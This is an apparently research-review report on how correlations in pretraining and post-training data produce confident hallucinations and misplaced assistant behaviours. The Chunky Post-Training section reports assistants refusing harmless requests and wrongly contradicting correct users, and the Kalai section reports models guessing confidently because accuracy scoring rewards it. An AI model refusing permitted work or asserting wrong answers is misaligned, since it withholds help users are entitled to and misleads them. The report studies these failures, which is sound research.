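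The same thing happened when Wang and colleagues continued pretraining SmolLM2-1.7B, an existing model with 1.7 billion parameters, on web text mixed with the biographies, which another model had reworded to sound more natural. The effect therefore isn't limited to small models trained only on biographies. But the association still came from text the researchers had added, not from the model's original pretraining.

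These detectors had to separate known people from strangers, not right answers from wrong ones. If the strangers had been real people from the same population, a guess based on the surname would have been right about 90% of the time at ρ = 0.9. The experiment shows that the detectors would fail to flag the other 10%, but it doesn't show that most confident guesses would be wrong.

### Training models to refuse

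Developers can also try to reduce hallucinations with refusal fine-tuning, which trains a model to respond "I don't know" to questions it can't answer. Wang and colleagues added refusal examples about strangers. They drew the strangers' names from the same distribution as the known people's names, so a model couldn't succeed just by refusing whenever a name looked unusual. They tested models with 100 million to 1 billion parameters on 5,000 known people and 5,000 strangers.

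As ρ rose, the models refused fewer questions about unknown people and correctly answered fewer questions about known people. Both effects also occurred in larger models.

A breakdown of one model's answers suggests that the second effect came from unnecessary refusals, not from surnames overriding the facts in the biographies. The model hardly ever gave a wrong answer about a known person. Nearly all of the lost accuracy came from replies of "I don't know" to questions it should have been able to answer. The planted link seems to have made known people and strangers harder to tell apart, so training the model to refuse questions about strangers also made it refuse some about known people.

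The experiment supports the prediction that a model will confidently place Anna Petrov in Russia if her biography is missing from the training text. It gives almost no support to the idea that her surname would still lead the model to do so if the biography were there and mentioned Chicago. However, the experiment's biographies covered each known person in 50 templates, far more repetition than most people get on the web.

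When the refusal examples covered only some of the six attributes, the model did not learn to refuse questions about the others. It seems to have learned to refuse each kind of question separately rather than learning a general rule about unfamiliar people.

### Why learning the pattern produces confident errors

Wang and colleagues explain these results with kernel regression, an older learning method that is simple enough to analyse exactly. It predicts the label of a new case from the labels of the training cases, giving more weight to similar ones.

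In their model, each case is a point on a sphere with a label of +1 or −1, which could stand for "born in Russia" and "born elsewhere". In the correlation region, a case's position predicts its label 99% of the time. In the noisy region, the label is a coin toss. The size of a prediction, ignoring its sign, measures confidence, and a detector flags any prediction whose size is below a fixed threshold. A simplified version of the argument goes like this:

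1. A new case in the correlation region has neighbours that nearly all share one label. If 99 of its 100 equally similar neighbours are +1 and one is −1, the prediction is (99 − 1) / 100 = 0.98.
2. A new case in the noisy region has about 50 neighbours of each kind, so the prediction is about 0.
3. A threshold of, say, 0.5 flags the guess in the noisy region but not the guess in the correlation region.
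4. One new case in 100 in the correlation region is an exception. The learner gets it wrong with the same confidence, 0.98, that it has for the other 99.

A learner can avoid this by memorising every training case and predicting zero everywhere else. Its guesses are then trivial to detect, but it has learned nothing that applies to new cases. At the other extreme, a learner that smooths over its training cases has almost no confidence in individual facts from the noisy region, so the detector flags facts the learner was trained on.

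The main theorem covers learners that fit every training case exactly and still predict new ones well, which Wang and colleagues consider the closest match to a large language model. As the training set grows, such a learner's confidence in unseen cases approaches 0.98 throughout the correlation region, so any confidence threshold below 0.98 fails in that region.

The model is heavily simplified, with only two labels, no text and no way to answer "I don't know". The comparison with neural networks relies on mathematical results for extremely wide networks, whose internal features hardly change during training, whereas real language models learn their features. The symbol ρ is the strength of the link in the biographies, but in the theory it is roughly the share of cases that fall in the correlation region, where the strength is fixed.

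The learner's confidence in the correlation region is also justified, since 99% of its guesses there are right. The theorem explains why you can't identify the errors from the learner's confidence, but it doesn't imply that there will be many.

### The check on GPT-5 and three other models

To look for the same effect in existing models, Wang and colleagues used SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. They tested GPT-5, DeepSeek-V3 and two smaller open models, GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3-30B-A3B. Nobody had planted a link in these models' training text, so there was no ρ to set. As a substitute, the researchers measured how often the names and terms in a question shared Wikipedia articles with those in the model's answer, using Jaccard similarity:

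J = articles that mention both / articles that mention either

If 1,000 articles mention one term, 500 mention another and 109 mention both, J is 109 / 1,391, or about 0.078.

The researchers asked each question ten times, took the most common answer, and sorted the answers into five groups by similarity. In the groups with higher similarity, the models rated their own confidence higher and gave the same answer more consistently. The internal detectors, which the researchers could run only on the two smaller models, became steadily worse as similarity rose, and most did barely better than guessing in the top group.

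The detectors' decline is better evidence than the rise in confidence. True answers also tend to appear in the same articles as the question's subject, as Florence does with Dante, so answers with high similarity may be right more often, which would justify more confidence. AUROC avoids this problem because it compares right answers with wrong ones within each group, whatever their proportions.

One question was which academic society elected the computer scientist Sarita Vikram Adve in 2020. The model answered the Association for Computing Machinery, but the right answer is the American Academy of Arts and Sciences.

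| Society | Similarity to "computer scientist" | Similarity to "Sarita Vikram Adve" |
|---|---|---|
| Association for Computing Machinery (model's answer) | 0.0785 | 0.0006 |
| American Academy of Arts and Sciences (right answer) | 0.0099 | 0.0002 |

Wang and colleagues conclude that her profession overrode the more specific information in her name. The figures are consistent with this, since "computer scientist" is about eight times as similar to the wrong society as to the right one. But her name is also more similar to the wrong society, so by this measure both clues favoured the wrong answer. Asking the question again without "computer scientist" would have shown whether those words mattered.

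Wikipedia counts can reasonably be used to roughly rank which names appear together in writing about the world, since Kandpal and colleagues found similar rankings across corpora. The counts can't show how often a pair appeared in a particular model's training text, whether the model learned the link, or whether the link is misleading or true.

Even within Wikipedia, Jaccard similarity is a loose substitute for ρ. Suppose ten articles mention an obscure scientist, and all ten also mention a society that appears in 10,000 articles. Her name then predicts the society perfectly, but J is only 10 / 10,000, or 0.001. Low values for little-known people, such as those for Adve's name, are therefore a very poor guide to the link's strength.

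### When a common statement displaces a rare one

Strangers are a special case because the training text contains nothing about them. In *The Law of Knowledge Overshadowing*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025) studied facts that are in the text but compete with more common ones. For example, a model trained on many copies of "Happy New Year" and few of "Happy Groundhog Day" might continue "Happy Groundhog" with "Year". The word "Groundhog" should be enough to predict "Day", but the more common phrase overshadows it.

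They measure the effect with a relative hallucination rate:

R = P(common answer | rare prompt) / P(common answer | common prompt)

If a model gives the common answer to 30% of rare prompts and 90% of common ones, R is 30/90, or 0.33. Dividing by the rate on common prompts adjusts for models that haven't fully learned the common statement.

Zhang and colleagues trained models from scratch on synthetic statements made of randomly chosen tokens, so no earlier knowledge could interfere. They varied model size, relative popularity (P) and relative length (L). P is the number of common statements for each rare one, and ranged from 2 to 100. L is the length of the whole prompt divided by the length of the part that distinguishes it. In "A famous singer in North Korea is", only "singer" distinguishes the prompt from one about a politician, so L is 7.

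The hallucination rate rose in a straight line with the logarithm of each. For popularity:

R = α log(P / P₀)

Here α and P₀ are constants fitted to the results. Under this formula, going from 5 common statements per rare one to 10 adds as much to the rate as going from 50 to 100. The formula can't hold for arbitrarily high ratios, since a model can't give the common answer to more than 100% of rare prompts.

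Zhang and colleagues next fine-tuned existing models with 160 million to 13 billion parameters on invented facts in ordinary English. In one set, five events took place in Dubai and a sixth in Istanbul. Curves fitted to the models trained from scratch predicted the fine-tuned models' hallucination rates with an average relative error of 8.0%, which is 4 percentage points for a true rate of 50%. This is strong evidence that the proportions in a training text affect these errors predictably, at least when researchers build the text from neatly competing pairs.

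The evidence from ordinary pretraining is much weaker. Zhang and colleagues asked OLMo-7B for outstanding female AI scientists, and its list included two men, Yann LeCun and Yoshua Bengio. They counted 431 mentions of male AI scientists in the model's public training text and none of female ones. In four similar examples, the more common combination appeared 1.6 to 22 times as often as the one requested. These examples do use counts from the pretraining text, but five selected prompts, with no comparison prompts where the counts are balanced, can't show that the imbalance caused the errors.

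They also give single examples from larger models. When asked a short question about a dead cat in Schrödinger's box, GPT-4o correctly gave a 0% chance that the cat was alive. When a longer description surrounded the word "dead", it answered 50%, as in the original thought experiment. The change fits the prediction about relative length, though a longer prompt can also cause errors in other ways.

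### Whether larger models do better

Both teams conclude that making models larger does not solve the problem. Wang and colleagues saw no improvement from 100 million to 1 billion parameters, while Zhang and colleagues found that larger models did worse in their experiment.

The results don't conflict, because Wang and colleagues tested recall and refusal after fine-tuning, while Zhang and colleagues measured how often models gave a common answer in place of a rare one from the training text. Zhang and colleagues conjecture that larger models compress their training text more efficiently and lose small distinctions in the process. Their comparison doesn't separate the effects of size and design, since the models came from several families, including Pythia, Mistral and Llama.

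Both teams also kept the synthetic text fixed while the models grew. Zhang and colleagues' text had at most about 20 million tokens, which is very little for a model with billions of parameters. Developers normally train larger models on more text, which would give rare facts more repetitions. Michaelov and colleagues found that, in ordinary pretraining, the largest models moved furthest from simple word statistics. Neither trend is a safe guide to current models, which are far larger.

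### Errors without a misleading association

*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), the journal version of *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, gives the main rival account, which requires no misleading association. Its central example is a birthday. A person's name provides no clue to the date, so if the training text omits the date, a model has no pattern linking the two to learn. But pretraining still teaches a base model that a date follows "was born on", so the model produces one.

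Their proof relates writing statements to judging them. Suppose that someone uses a model's probabilities to classify responses, counting a response as valid if its probability is above a certain threshold. The test set is half valid responses and half random errors. Then:

error rate in writing ≥ 2 × error rate in judging − (valid responses / possible errors) − δ

The last term, δ, measures miscalibration and is small for a typical base model. For an unknown birthday, the right date and "I don't know" are valid responses, and the other 364 dates are errors. If the model is no better than chance at telling right dates from wrong ones, its error rate when generating an answer is at least 2 × 0.5 − 2/364 − δ, or about 99% when δ is small.

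Kalai and colleagues estimate how many facts a model is at risk of getting wrong from the share that appear exactly once in the training text. If 20% of birthday facts appear once, a base model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. The reasoning goes back to Alan Turing, who showed that the number of things seen only once in a sample can be used to estimate how much remains unseen. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023) contains an earlier version of the result, which did not account for prompts or "I don't know" answers.

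The second half of the account explains why post-training doesn't remove these errors. Most tests give one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A model with a 30% chance of being right therefore scores 0.3 points on average by guessing and none by abstaining. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* examines ten popular benchmarks, nine of which give no credit for "I don't know". If tests instead deducted 3 points for each wrong answer, the same guess would score 0.3 − 0.7 × 3 = −1.8 points on average, and guessing would score higher than abstaining only above 75% confidence.

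Kalai and colleagues tested the effect of scoring on Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5, again with SimpleQA. They generated two answers to each question and withheld the answer if the two disagreed. This reduced both errors and accuracy, so a leaderboard that ranks models by accuracy would discourage developers from using the check. When the scoring rules penalised errors and were stated in the prompt, the same check improved every model's score.

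The trial shows that accuracy scores favour guessing, but not how much of the models' existing tendency to guess came from such scores. Measuring that would require training otherwise identical models under different scoring rules.

### Confidence in wrong answers

The two accounts are easier to reconcile than they first appear. Kalai and colleagues' proof about rare facts assumes that each right answer is random and unrelated to the others, which is essentially Wang and colleagues' training text at ρ = 0. Raising ρ gradually turns one situation into the other. But the accounts lead to different predictions about a base model's errors:

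| | Rare fact, no association | Misleading association |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence when wrong | Low, with probability spread over many answers | High, with most probability on one answer |
| Asking again | The wrong answer tends to change | The wrong answer tends to stay the same |
| Content of the error | Any plausible answer | The answer that usually goes with the clue |
| Rewarding "I don't know" | Should prevent most errors | Helps only if the required confidence is very high |

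DeepSeek-V3's answers about Adam Kalai's birthday fit the first column. In three attempts it gave three different dates, all wrong, although it was told to answer only if it knew. *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (2024) makes a similar distinction. Its method targets wrong answers that change with irrelevant details such as the random seed, not answers that are consistently wrong. Kalai and colleagues' two-answer check should also miss such consistent errors, because a strong association would produce the same wrong answer twice.

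Better scoring would not fully solve the problem. In the toy biographies from the start of the report, a model whose only evidence is the -ov surname is 80% confident in Russia every time. If the rules require 75% confidence, it always answers and is wrong about 200 people, while a 90% requirement means it never answers and loses the 800 correct guesses.

Confidence is a less useful test in finished assistants. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* reproduces OpenAI results in which GPT-4 was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions before reinforcement learning, a form of post-training, and less so afterwards. An assistant's confident error may therefore have begun as an uncertain guess about a rare fact.

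All four models in the SimpleQA trial were overconfident. Even when the prompt set the stakes so that answering was worthwhile only above 75% confidence, more than a quarter of the answers they gave without the two-answer check were wrong. Either account could explain this overconfidence.

In *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025) tried to separate the two kinds of error in existing models. They asked LLaMA-3-8B and Mistral-7B to complete factual statements, then blocked the flow of information from the subject's name to the end of the prompt. They classed an error as associated if this changed the output probabilities more than it did for the average correct answer, and as unassociated otherwise. Their example of an associated error is a model saying that Barack Obama was born in Chicago, a city strongly linked to his name. An unassociated error might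 be a random city given for someone the model has no information about.

LLaMA made 8,787 errors on 12,293 statements, and 16% of those errors were associated. Detectors had an AUROC of 0.86 to 0.93 on the unassociated errors but only 0.48 to 0.69 on the associated ones. After refusal training, the model refused 82% of the questions in the unassociated group and 33% of those in the associated group. Wang and colleagues produced the same pattern by raising ρ, but LLaMA had not been trained on planted links.

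The 16% is a rough estimate of the share of errors that associations might explain. It depends on where Cheang and colleagues set the cut-off, and an answer can depend on the subject's name even if the two did not often appear together in the training text. Associated errors made up about 1% of LLaMA's errors on the least popular subjects, measured by Wikipedia page views, and 29% on the most popular.

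## Training on links between the form of a request and its answer

Wang and colleagues planted links between names and facts. Training can also link the form of a request, such as its grammar, its layout or a stray string of characters, to a certain kind of answer. Three groups have studied such links, all in data used to train models after pretraining. Their results give reason to be cautious about attributing an assistant's odd habits to web text.

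Most of this data is for fine-tuning, which trains an existing model further on a smaller, more specialised set of examples. Post-training usually includes a round of fine-tuning, in which developers collect prompts with good responses and train the model to produce those responses.

### Sentence patterns as clues to the subject

Shaib, Suriyakumar and colleagues (2025), in *Learning the Wrong Lessons*, studied syntactic templates, which are sequences of parts of speech that recur in a body of text. "Where is Paris located?" follows the template adverb, verb, proper noun, past participle, and so does "Where was Dante born?". A template is spuriously predictive of a subject area, on their definition, when it is much more common in that area than in the dataset as a whole:

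P(template | area) ≫ P(template)

Dividing the left side by the right gives the ratio inside the formula for pointwise mutual information, with sentence patterns and subject areas in place of words.

To plant such links, they took pairs such as Paris and France from a collection of Wikipedia facts, sorted them by relation (country, occupation, genre and so on), and gave each relation its own sentence pattern. For countries, the training sentence was "Paris is generally understood to have a fundamental association with", and the model had to supply "France". The wording was deliberately vague, because a phrase like "is located in" would have revealed through its meaning that the question was about geography. The dataset had 21,606 examples covering 17 relations in four areas (places, people, organisations and creative works).

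Shaib and colleagues fine-tuned OLMo 2 models on these sentences and tested them under five conditions. The table gives the accuracy of the 13-billion-parameter Instruct version, which had already been post-trained. The examples use the pattern for countries. The last column uses a pattern from another area, so the model might have to name a country after a sentence pattern it had seen only with genres.

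| Condition | Example | Own area's pattern | Another area's pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact training sentence | Paris is generally understood to have a fundamental association with | 0.94 | 0.40 |
| Synonyms, same pattern | Paris is broadly accepted to have a significant connection to | 0.93 | 0.42 |
| Antonyms, same pattern | Paris is specifically perceived to lack a superficial detachment with | 0.93 | 0.56 |
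| Disfluent: random words, same pattern | Paris operates bleakly frozen to squeeze every purple happiness under | 0.13 | 0.24 |
| Paraphrase: same meaning, new pattern | One would be correct to state that a fundamental association exists between Paris and | 0.84 | 0.50 |

Accuracy with the exact sentence fell from 0.94 to 0.40 when the syntactic pattern came from another area, but replacing words with their antonyms barely changed accuracy if the pattern stayed the same. Shaib and colleagues conclude that syntax can override meaning. Neither a larger model nor earlier post-training prevented the drop. Accuracy fell from 0.93 to 0.42 for the smallest Instruct model, which has 1 billion parameters, and from 0.94 to 0.37 for the 13-billion-parameter base model.

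The results on disfluent prompts complicate this conclusion. The paper opens with the nonsense question "Quickly sit Paris clouded?", to which a model still replies "France", but the models in the experiment seldom answered disfluent prompts this way. These prompts have the same sequence of parts of speech as the training sentence. If the models had relied on that sequence alone, they should have scored about as well on disfluent prompts as on synonym prompts, but the 13-billion-parameter model scored 0.13 on the disfluent ones.

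This may be because the models relied on small connecting words. In the examples above, the synonym and antonym versions both keep "is", "to" and "a" from the training sentence, while the disfluent version keeps only "to". The antonym example is also a weak test of meaning, because to "lack a superficial detachment" roughly means to be connected.

How far the planted link misled the models is also debatable. The sentences are so vague that the pattern may be the only clue to which fact about a subject such as Paris the model should give. For example, one model completed "There is a fundamental association linking Catalonia with its corresponding" with "province". In training, the correct completion of that pattern had always been the kind of thing the subject was, but the answer was marked wrong because the expected answer was Spain. A better baseline would be a model fine-tuned on the same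 facts with the sentence patterns shuffled among the relations.

### The same test on finished models

Shaib and colleagues then looked for such links in models they had not fine-tuned. They used prompts from FlanV2, a post-training collection in which each example from an older dataset is turned into an instruction using one of several fixed templates. The tasks included labelling the sentiment of tweets and judging whether one sentence follows from another.

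They didn't know which examples each model had seen with which template, so they judged by the model's answers. They treated a template as familiar for an example if the model answered that example correctly with the template's exact wording, and as unfamiliar otherwise. The table shows accuracy after they replaced words in the templates with synonyms.

| Model | Tweets, familiar | Tweets, unfamiliar | Sentence pairs, familiar | Sentence pairs, unfamiliar |
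|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2-7B | 0.85 | 0.48 | 0.61 | 0.46 |
| Llama-4-Maverick | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.84 | 0.81 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 1.00 | 0.44 | 0.53 | 0.22 |
| GPT-4o | 0.69 | 0.36 | 0.44 | 0.21 |

Accuracy fell in every model except Llama-4-Maverick, where it barely changed. However, sorting the templates this way makes some drop likely whatever the cause. Slightly rewording a prompt usually doesn't change whether it works, so any model that is sensitive to prompts should show a gap.

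The detailed results don't fit a link with syntax very well either. OLMo-2-7B is the only one of the four models that was definitely trained on these two datasets. On familiar tweet templates, it scored 0.46 with antonyms and 0.15 with disfluent wording. The researchers classify high scores with synonyms and low scores in those two conditions as a sign of a link with particular words. Llama-4-Maverick's scores on familiar tweet templates are multiples of one sixth in every condition, so the test may have used very few prompts.

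Shaib and colleagues describe their results for GPT-4o and Llama 4 as speculative because they can't confirm that these models were trained on FlanV2. They also report that links between the form of a request and its answer can weaken a model's refusals of harmful requests.

### One date in each review

The planted cue can be much simpler than a sentence pattern. Mateos Salles and colleagues inserted a date, such as 2014-09-25, at a random place in the training texts of one class and left the other class's texts unchanged. They count the date as a single token, although many models would split it into several.

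They define a spurious token by how much it reveals about the label, using conditional entropy:

H(label | token) = −Σ P(label | token) log₂ P(label | token)

With two classes, a word that appears equally often in both leaves 1 bit of uncertainty about the class. A word that appears in positive reviews 60% of the time leaves 0.97 bits, which is typical of ordinary vocabulary. The date leaves no uncertainty, so a model can reduce its training loss to almost nothing without using the review.

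They fine-tuned the models with LoRA, a cheap method that freezes the original parameters and trains a small set of added ones. A setting called the rank controls how many. At test time they put a date into every one of 25,000 texts, whatever its class, and counted the predictions:

| Fine-tuning data | Predicted class 0 | Predicted class 1 |
|---|---|---|
| No dates | 14,003 | 10,997 |
| Dates in class 0 | 24,686 | 314 |
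| Dates in class 1 | 512 | 24,488 |

The classifier fine-tuned without dates gave fairly balanced predictions. The one fine-tuned with the date in class 0 examples put nearly 99% of the texts in class 0, and the one fine-tuned with the date in class 1 examples put 98% in class 1. Because only the fine-tuning data differed, these results clearly demonstrate all three links in the chain from text to output for a correlation that the researchers added after pretraining.

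A perfect correlation is an extreme case, so they also added tokens to only half of one class's texts. They compared accuracy on test texts that had the token in its usual class with accuracy on texts without it. When the added tokens came to a tenth of a review's length, the smallest model, with 22 million parameters, was 20.1 points more accurate with them at the lowest rank and 7.0 points at the highest. For Llama-3-8B, the gap was below 1 point at every rank.

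This measure can make a strong model look safer than it is. A model that labels 95% of ordinary reviews correctly can gain at most 5 points from a token that indicates the answer, however much it relies on that token. Putting the token in reviews of the wrong class, as in the table above, avoids this limit. Size did not reliably protect models, since a 24-billion-parameter Mistral model had a gap of 12.3 points.

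When each text had only one added token, a higher rank instead tended to increase the model's reliance on it. Mateos Salles (2026), in *When Efficiency Enables Shortcuts*, explains this as competition for the limited capacity of the added parameters. Adding the token shifts the model's internal representation of every text in roughly the same direction, so even the lowest rank can capture that shift. A review's meaning takes many directions, which only a higher rank can capture. Extra capacity mostly strengthens the model's response to the token when it is rare but decisive, but goes to representing meaning when tokens are so plentiful that the model has already fully exploited them.

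Mateos Salles does not claim to have proved this explanation. It assumes that the pretrained model does not already associate the token with either class, which seems reasonable for a date in a film review but would be a poor assumption for a word such as "masterpiece".

### Searching assistants for misplaced behaviour

The planted cues show what fine-tuning can do, but not what developers' own data has done. *Chunky Post-Training* (Murray, Qi and colleagues, 2026) examined finished assistants. Developers assemble post-training data from many separate datasets, which the paper calls "chunks", each meant to teach one behaviour, such as writing code or correcting false claims. The prompts in a chunk tend to share features that nobody chose, and a model may learn to treat them as a signal for the behaviour.

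Their search tool, SURF (Surfacing Unintended Response Failures), needs only the ability to send prompts to a model and read its replies. It works as follows:

1. A researcher describes a failure in words, such as contradicting a user who is right.
2. The program draws up to five descriptions of a prompt from a large pool, such as "the query is in Russian", and a language model writes a prompt that fits them all.
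3. The assistant under test replies, and a judge model scores the reply from 0 (no failure) to 100.
4. The program keeps the prompts with the highest scores. It gives each description a weight equal to the total score of the kept prompts that used it, then draws the next round's descriptions according to those weights.

If "asks a yes-or-no question" appears in three kept prompts that scored 90, 80 and 70, its weight is 240. A description that appears in only one kept prompt, which scored 60, has a weight of 60, so the program draws it a quarter as often. The search therefore moves towards descriptions of prompts that make the assistant fail.

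Murray and colleagues searched for prompts that produced five kinds of misplaced behaviour: refusing a harmless request, contradicting a correct user, analysing a distressing message coldly, writing unnecessary code, and using unnecessary mathematics. The search ended with 75 prompts for each model and behaviour, and the table shows the percentage of them that produced the behaviour.

| Model | Refusal | Contradiction | Analysis | Code | Mathematics |
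|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 100 | 52 | 12 | 28 | 0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 100 | 39 | 91 | 15 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 1 | 9 | 39 | 32 | 0 |
| GPT-5.1 | 100 | 23 | 63 | 0 | 4 |
| Gemini 3 | 13 | 12 | 88 | 12 | 8 |
| Grok 4.1 mini | 100 | 13 | 60 | 4 | 24 |
| Tülu 3 | 97 | 85 | 100 | 47 | 13 |

These rates describe only the worst prompts each search could find, so they don't estimate how often users meet the failures. A rate of 100% means that every prompt on the search's final list produced a failure. A typical search runs 15 copies of the program at once, each trying 360 prompts a round for 5 to 15 rounds, so the 75 final prompts come from roughly 27,000 to 81,000 attempts. If GPT-5.1 refused only one harmless request in 300, a search that size could still fill the list.

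Comparisons between models also need care. The pool of descriptions came from Tülu 3's training data, so the search may work especially well on that model. Claude Opus 4.5 had some of the lowest rates of contradiction and refusal, but it also helped judge the replies, including its own.

The failures were repeatable. Murray and colleagues took the 45 best prompts from each of nine searches, reworded each one 20 times and sampled 100 replies to every version. Except in the searches for misplaced mathematics, average failure rates were generally in the tens of percent, only slightly lower than for the original wording. When they tested Claude models with Anthropic's published system prompt, the standing instructions that accompany a user's message in its app, failures were much rarer but still occurred.

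### "Is 5+8=13?"

When asked "Is 5+8=13?", Claude Haiku 4.5 replied that this was incorrect and that the correct answer was 5+8=13. It made the same mistake on most small sums, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 made it on many. The model had the right sum, so its error was in rejecting the equation.

Murray and colleagues asked Haiku a similar question in about 60 different ways, 20 times each. The table shows a few of them, with the share of replies in which the model wrongly disagreed.

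| Question | Disagreed |
|---|---|
| Is 2+5=7? | 100% |
| Does 2+5 equal 7? | 100% |
| Is it correct that 2+5=7? | 100% |
| Is two+5=7? | 65% |
| Is it true that 2+5=7? | 0% |
| Is (2+5)=7? | 0% |
| 2+5=7? | 0% |

Adding a pair of brackets, or changing "correct" to "true", changed the model's answers from always wrong to always right. The format tests showed the same kind of sensitivity, but here it appeared in one short question to an assistant, with no solved examples. The researchers found no clear rule. They suspect that training against false claims went too far, but they don't trace the behaviour to any particular data.

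### Tracing failures to Tülu 3's training data

Researchers can trace Tülu 3's failures to its training data because its developer, the research institute Ai2, published all the post-training data it used to turn Meta's Llama 3.1 into an assistant. Murray and colleagues built TURF (Tracing Unintended Responses via Features) to do this. A language model writes ten short descriptions, or features, of every training prompt and ten of every response. When the assistant fails, TURF picks the feature of its reply that best explains the failure, finds the 1,000 most similar features of training responses, and counts the features of the prompts paired with those responses. The feature of the failing prompt with the highest count is the suspected trigger.

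Tülu 3, for instance, sometimes wrote code when a prompt merely used formal language. TURF attributed 831 of the 1,000 matches to formal, elaborate vocabulary. The word "elucidate" appears about 2,000 times in the training data, 85% of them in a single coding dataset.

A count of 831 is hard to interpret alone, because TURF does not adjust for how common a feature is. If 80% of all training prompts used formal language, 831 matches in 1,000 would be close to the 800 expected by chance. Pointwise mutual information makes this correction for words, and a similar correction would help here.

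The evidence is stronger for LaTeX, a notation for typesetting mathematics. It appears in 23% of the prompts in one of Tülu 3's mathematics datasets but in 0.07% of those in the others. In that dataset, 65% of the responses use a Python program for algebra, which Tülu 3 can't run. When the researchers added LaTeX to ordinary mathematics questions without changing their meaning, the model used the program 50% more often. Its accuracy fell because it made up the program's output, often wrongly. The habit persisted after a later stage of reinforcement learning that rewarded correct answers to mathematics problems.

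Another test presented 1,500 logic questions in the format of Tülu 3's data-extraction tasks, with headings such as "Context:". Tülu 3's replies became 70% shorter, often a single word with no reasoning shown, and its accuracy fell by 14%. The format hardly affected Qwen2-7B, a model from another developer. Tülu 3's training is therefore the likely cause, but the two models also differ in their pretraining, so another assistant built on Llama 3.1 would have been a better control.

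### Removing the suspected data

One of Tülu 3's datasets has about 11,000 prompts that teach the model to push back against users. About 250 of them ask questions that falsely credit someone with an invention, such as when James Watt invented the airplane, and the response denies the claim. Tülu 3 also denies true claims in the same form, including that Benjamin Franklin invented the lightning rod. Only changing the data can show that it caused this behaviour.

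Murray and colleagues trained new versions of the model with different numbers of these denials and different numbers of added examples that correctly accept a true invention. Removing denials and adding acceptances each reduced the false denials. Leaving out the larger dataset also reduced them, so the 250 examples were not the only cause. Balancing the data therefore weakened the spurious link between the form of the question and denial, and every version still rejected more than 90% of the false claims.

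Tülu 3 often ends its solution to a two-part mathematics problem with "I hope it is correct". More than 100,000 training examples pair such a problem with this phrase, and 93% of the prompts with parts numbered 1 and 2 have a response that includes it. When researchers removed the phrase from the fine-tuning data, the resulting model never used it on such problems. Both models started from the same pretrained Llama 3.1, so pretraining alone can't have produced the behaviour.

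A small dataset can have such effects. Only 220 of Tülu 3's roughly 940,000 fine-tuning prompts train it to name Ai2 as its developer, yet its answers sometimes credit Ai2 with other companies' models too. Similar behaviours appeared in versions of Tülu 3 with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters. The main gap in this work is that the removal experiments stopped after supervised fine-tuning. Later training stages strengthened some behaviours and weakened others, in ways that Murray and colleagues could not predict.

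### Telling post-training from pretraining

In all three studies, the correlation was, or appears to have been, in data the models saw after pretraining, so an assistant's sensitivity to form doesn't have to come from web text. This affects how to interpret the format tests on GPT-3.5, GPT-4o and other assistants, because a separator or layout that lowers performance could resemble a post-training dataset that taught some other behaviour. But post-training can't explain all of the sensitivity, since performance also varied widely across formats in base versions of LLaMA-2, which had no post-training.

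*It's the Humans, Not the Data* (Bladon and Bent, 2026) compared seven base models with the assistants built from them, using invented disputes in which the model had to choose which country had acted more justifiably. Preference was measured in log-odds, where 0 is neutral. For Alibaba's Qwen 2.5, the preference for China was −0.15 in the base model, statistically indistinguishable from neutral, and +2.91 in the assistant, or odds of about 18 to 1. In six of the seven model families, post-training shifted preferences in the direction expected from the developer's home country or region.

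Such comparisons between base and post-trained models have two weaknesses. First, a base model may have a preference that the test doesn't reveal. Mistral's base model, for example, gave the two permitted answers a combined probability of only 0.04%. Second, the published "base" model may have been trained on instructions. Bladon and Bent suspect this of GLM 4, one of their seven models, which behaved unlike the others. Dolma 1.7, an open pretraining corpus, also includes the FLAN instruction collection. *From Fallback to Frontline* (2026), which compares the two kinds of model as annotators of human opinions, calls its comparison "soft evidence" and suggests keeping pretraining fixed while varying the post-training.

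Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025), in *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, went further by swapping instruction data between two pretrained models, OLMo-7B and T5-11B. They fine-tuned each model on each of two datasets, with three random seeds per combination. They scored the fine-tuned models on 32 human-like errors of judgement, such as letting an irrelevant number influence an estimate, and measured how much their scores differed.

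| Models grouped by | Average distance within a group | Average distance between groups |
|---|---|---|
| Pretrained model | 1.18 | 1.33 |
| Instruction dataset | 1.24 | 1.28 |

Models that shared a pretrained model resembled each other more than models that shared instruction data, and the same was true of publicly available versions of Llama-2 and Mistral. The groups still overlapped considerably. OLMo and T5 also differ in architecture, so the result suggests an effect of the pretrained model as a whole, not specifically of its pretraining text.

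In *Tracing LLM Bias across Training*, Yahia, Zhou and colleagues (2026) studied social stereotypes in language models and their pretraining text. They used pairs of sentences, such as one that calls Italians lazy and one that calls them diligent. Using pointwise mutual information, they calculated how much more strongly the group was associated with the stereotyped words than with the alternatives in samples of each model's own pretraining text. They then compared this difference with the model's preference between the sentences, adjusting for word frequency and sentence length.

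Before training there was no correlation between the two. The correlation was consistently significant from the 2,000th training step onward, and in OLMo 2 it remained fairly stable through post-training. One would expect this timing if the preference came from pretraining text, but the evidence is still correlational, and changing the pretraining data had uneven effects. For instance, removing Reddit moved the gender scores closer to neutral on two tests but moved the race scores in opposite directions.

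The source evidently depends on the behaviour, since stereotypes seem to form early in pretraining and Qwen's preference for China appeared only afterwards. Nobody can settle where format sensitivity comes from by analogy with either. A direct test would vary both stages at once. Researchers could pretrain two models on the same documents, one with colons after labels and one with dashes, then give a copy of each model post-training with colons and another copy post-training with dashes. For each of the four models, they would measure how many points more accurate it is with colons than with dashes. The results might look like this:

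| | Post-training with colons | Post-training with dashes |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining with colons | +12 | +4 |
| Pretraining with dashes | +8 | 0 |

In this invented example, changing the pretraining text moves the result by 4 points in either column, and changing the post-training data moves it by 8 points in either row. Post-training therefore has twice the effect. If the pretraining effect were 4 points in one column and zero in the other, one of the two sets of post-training data would be erasing what the model had learned from its pretraining text.

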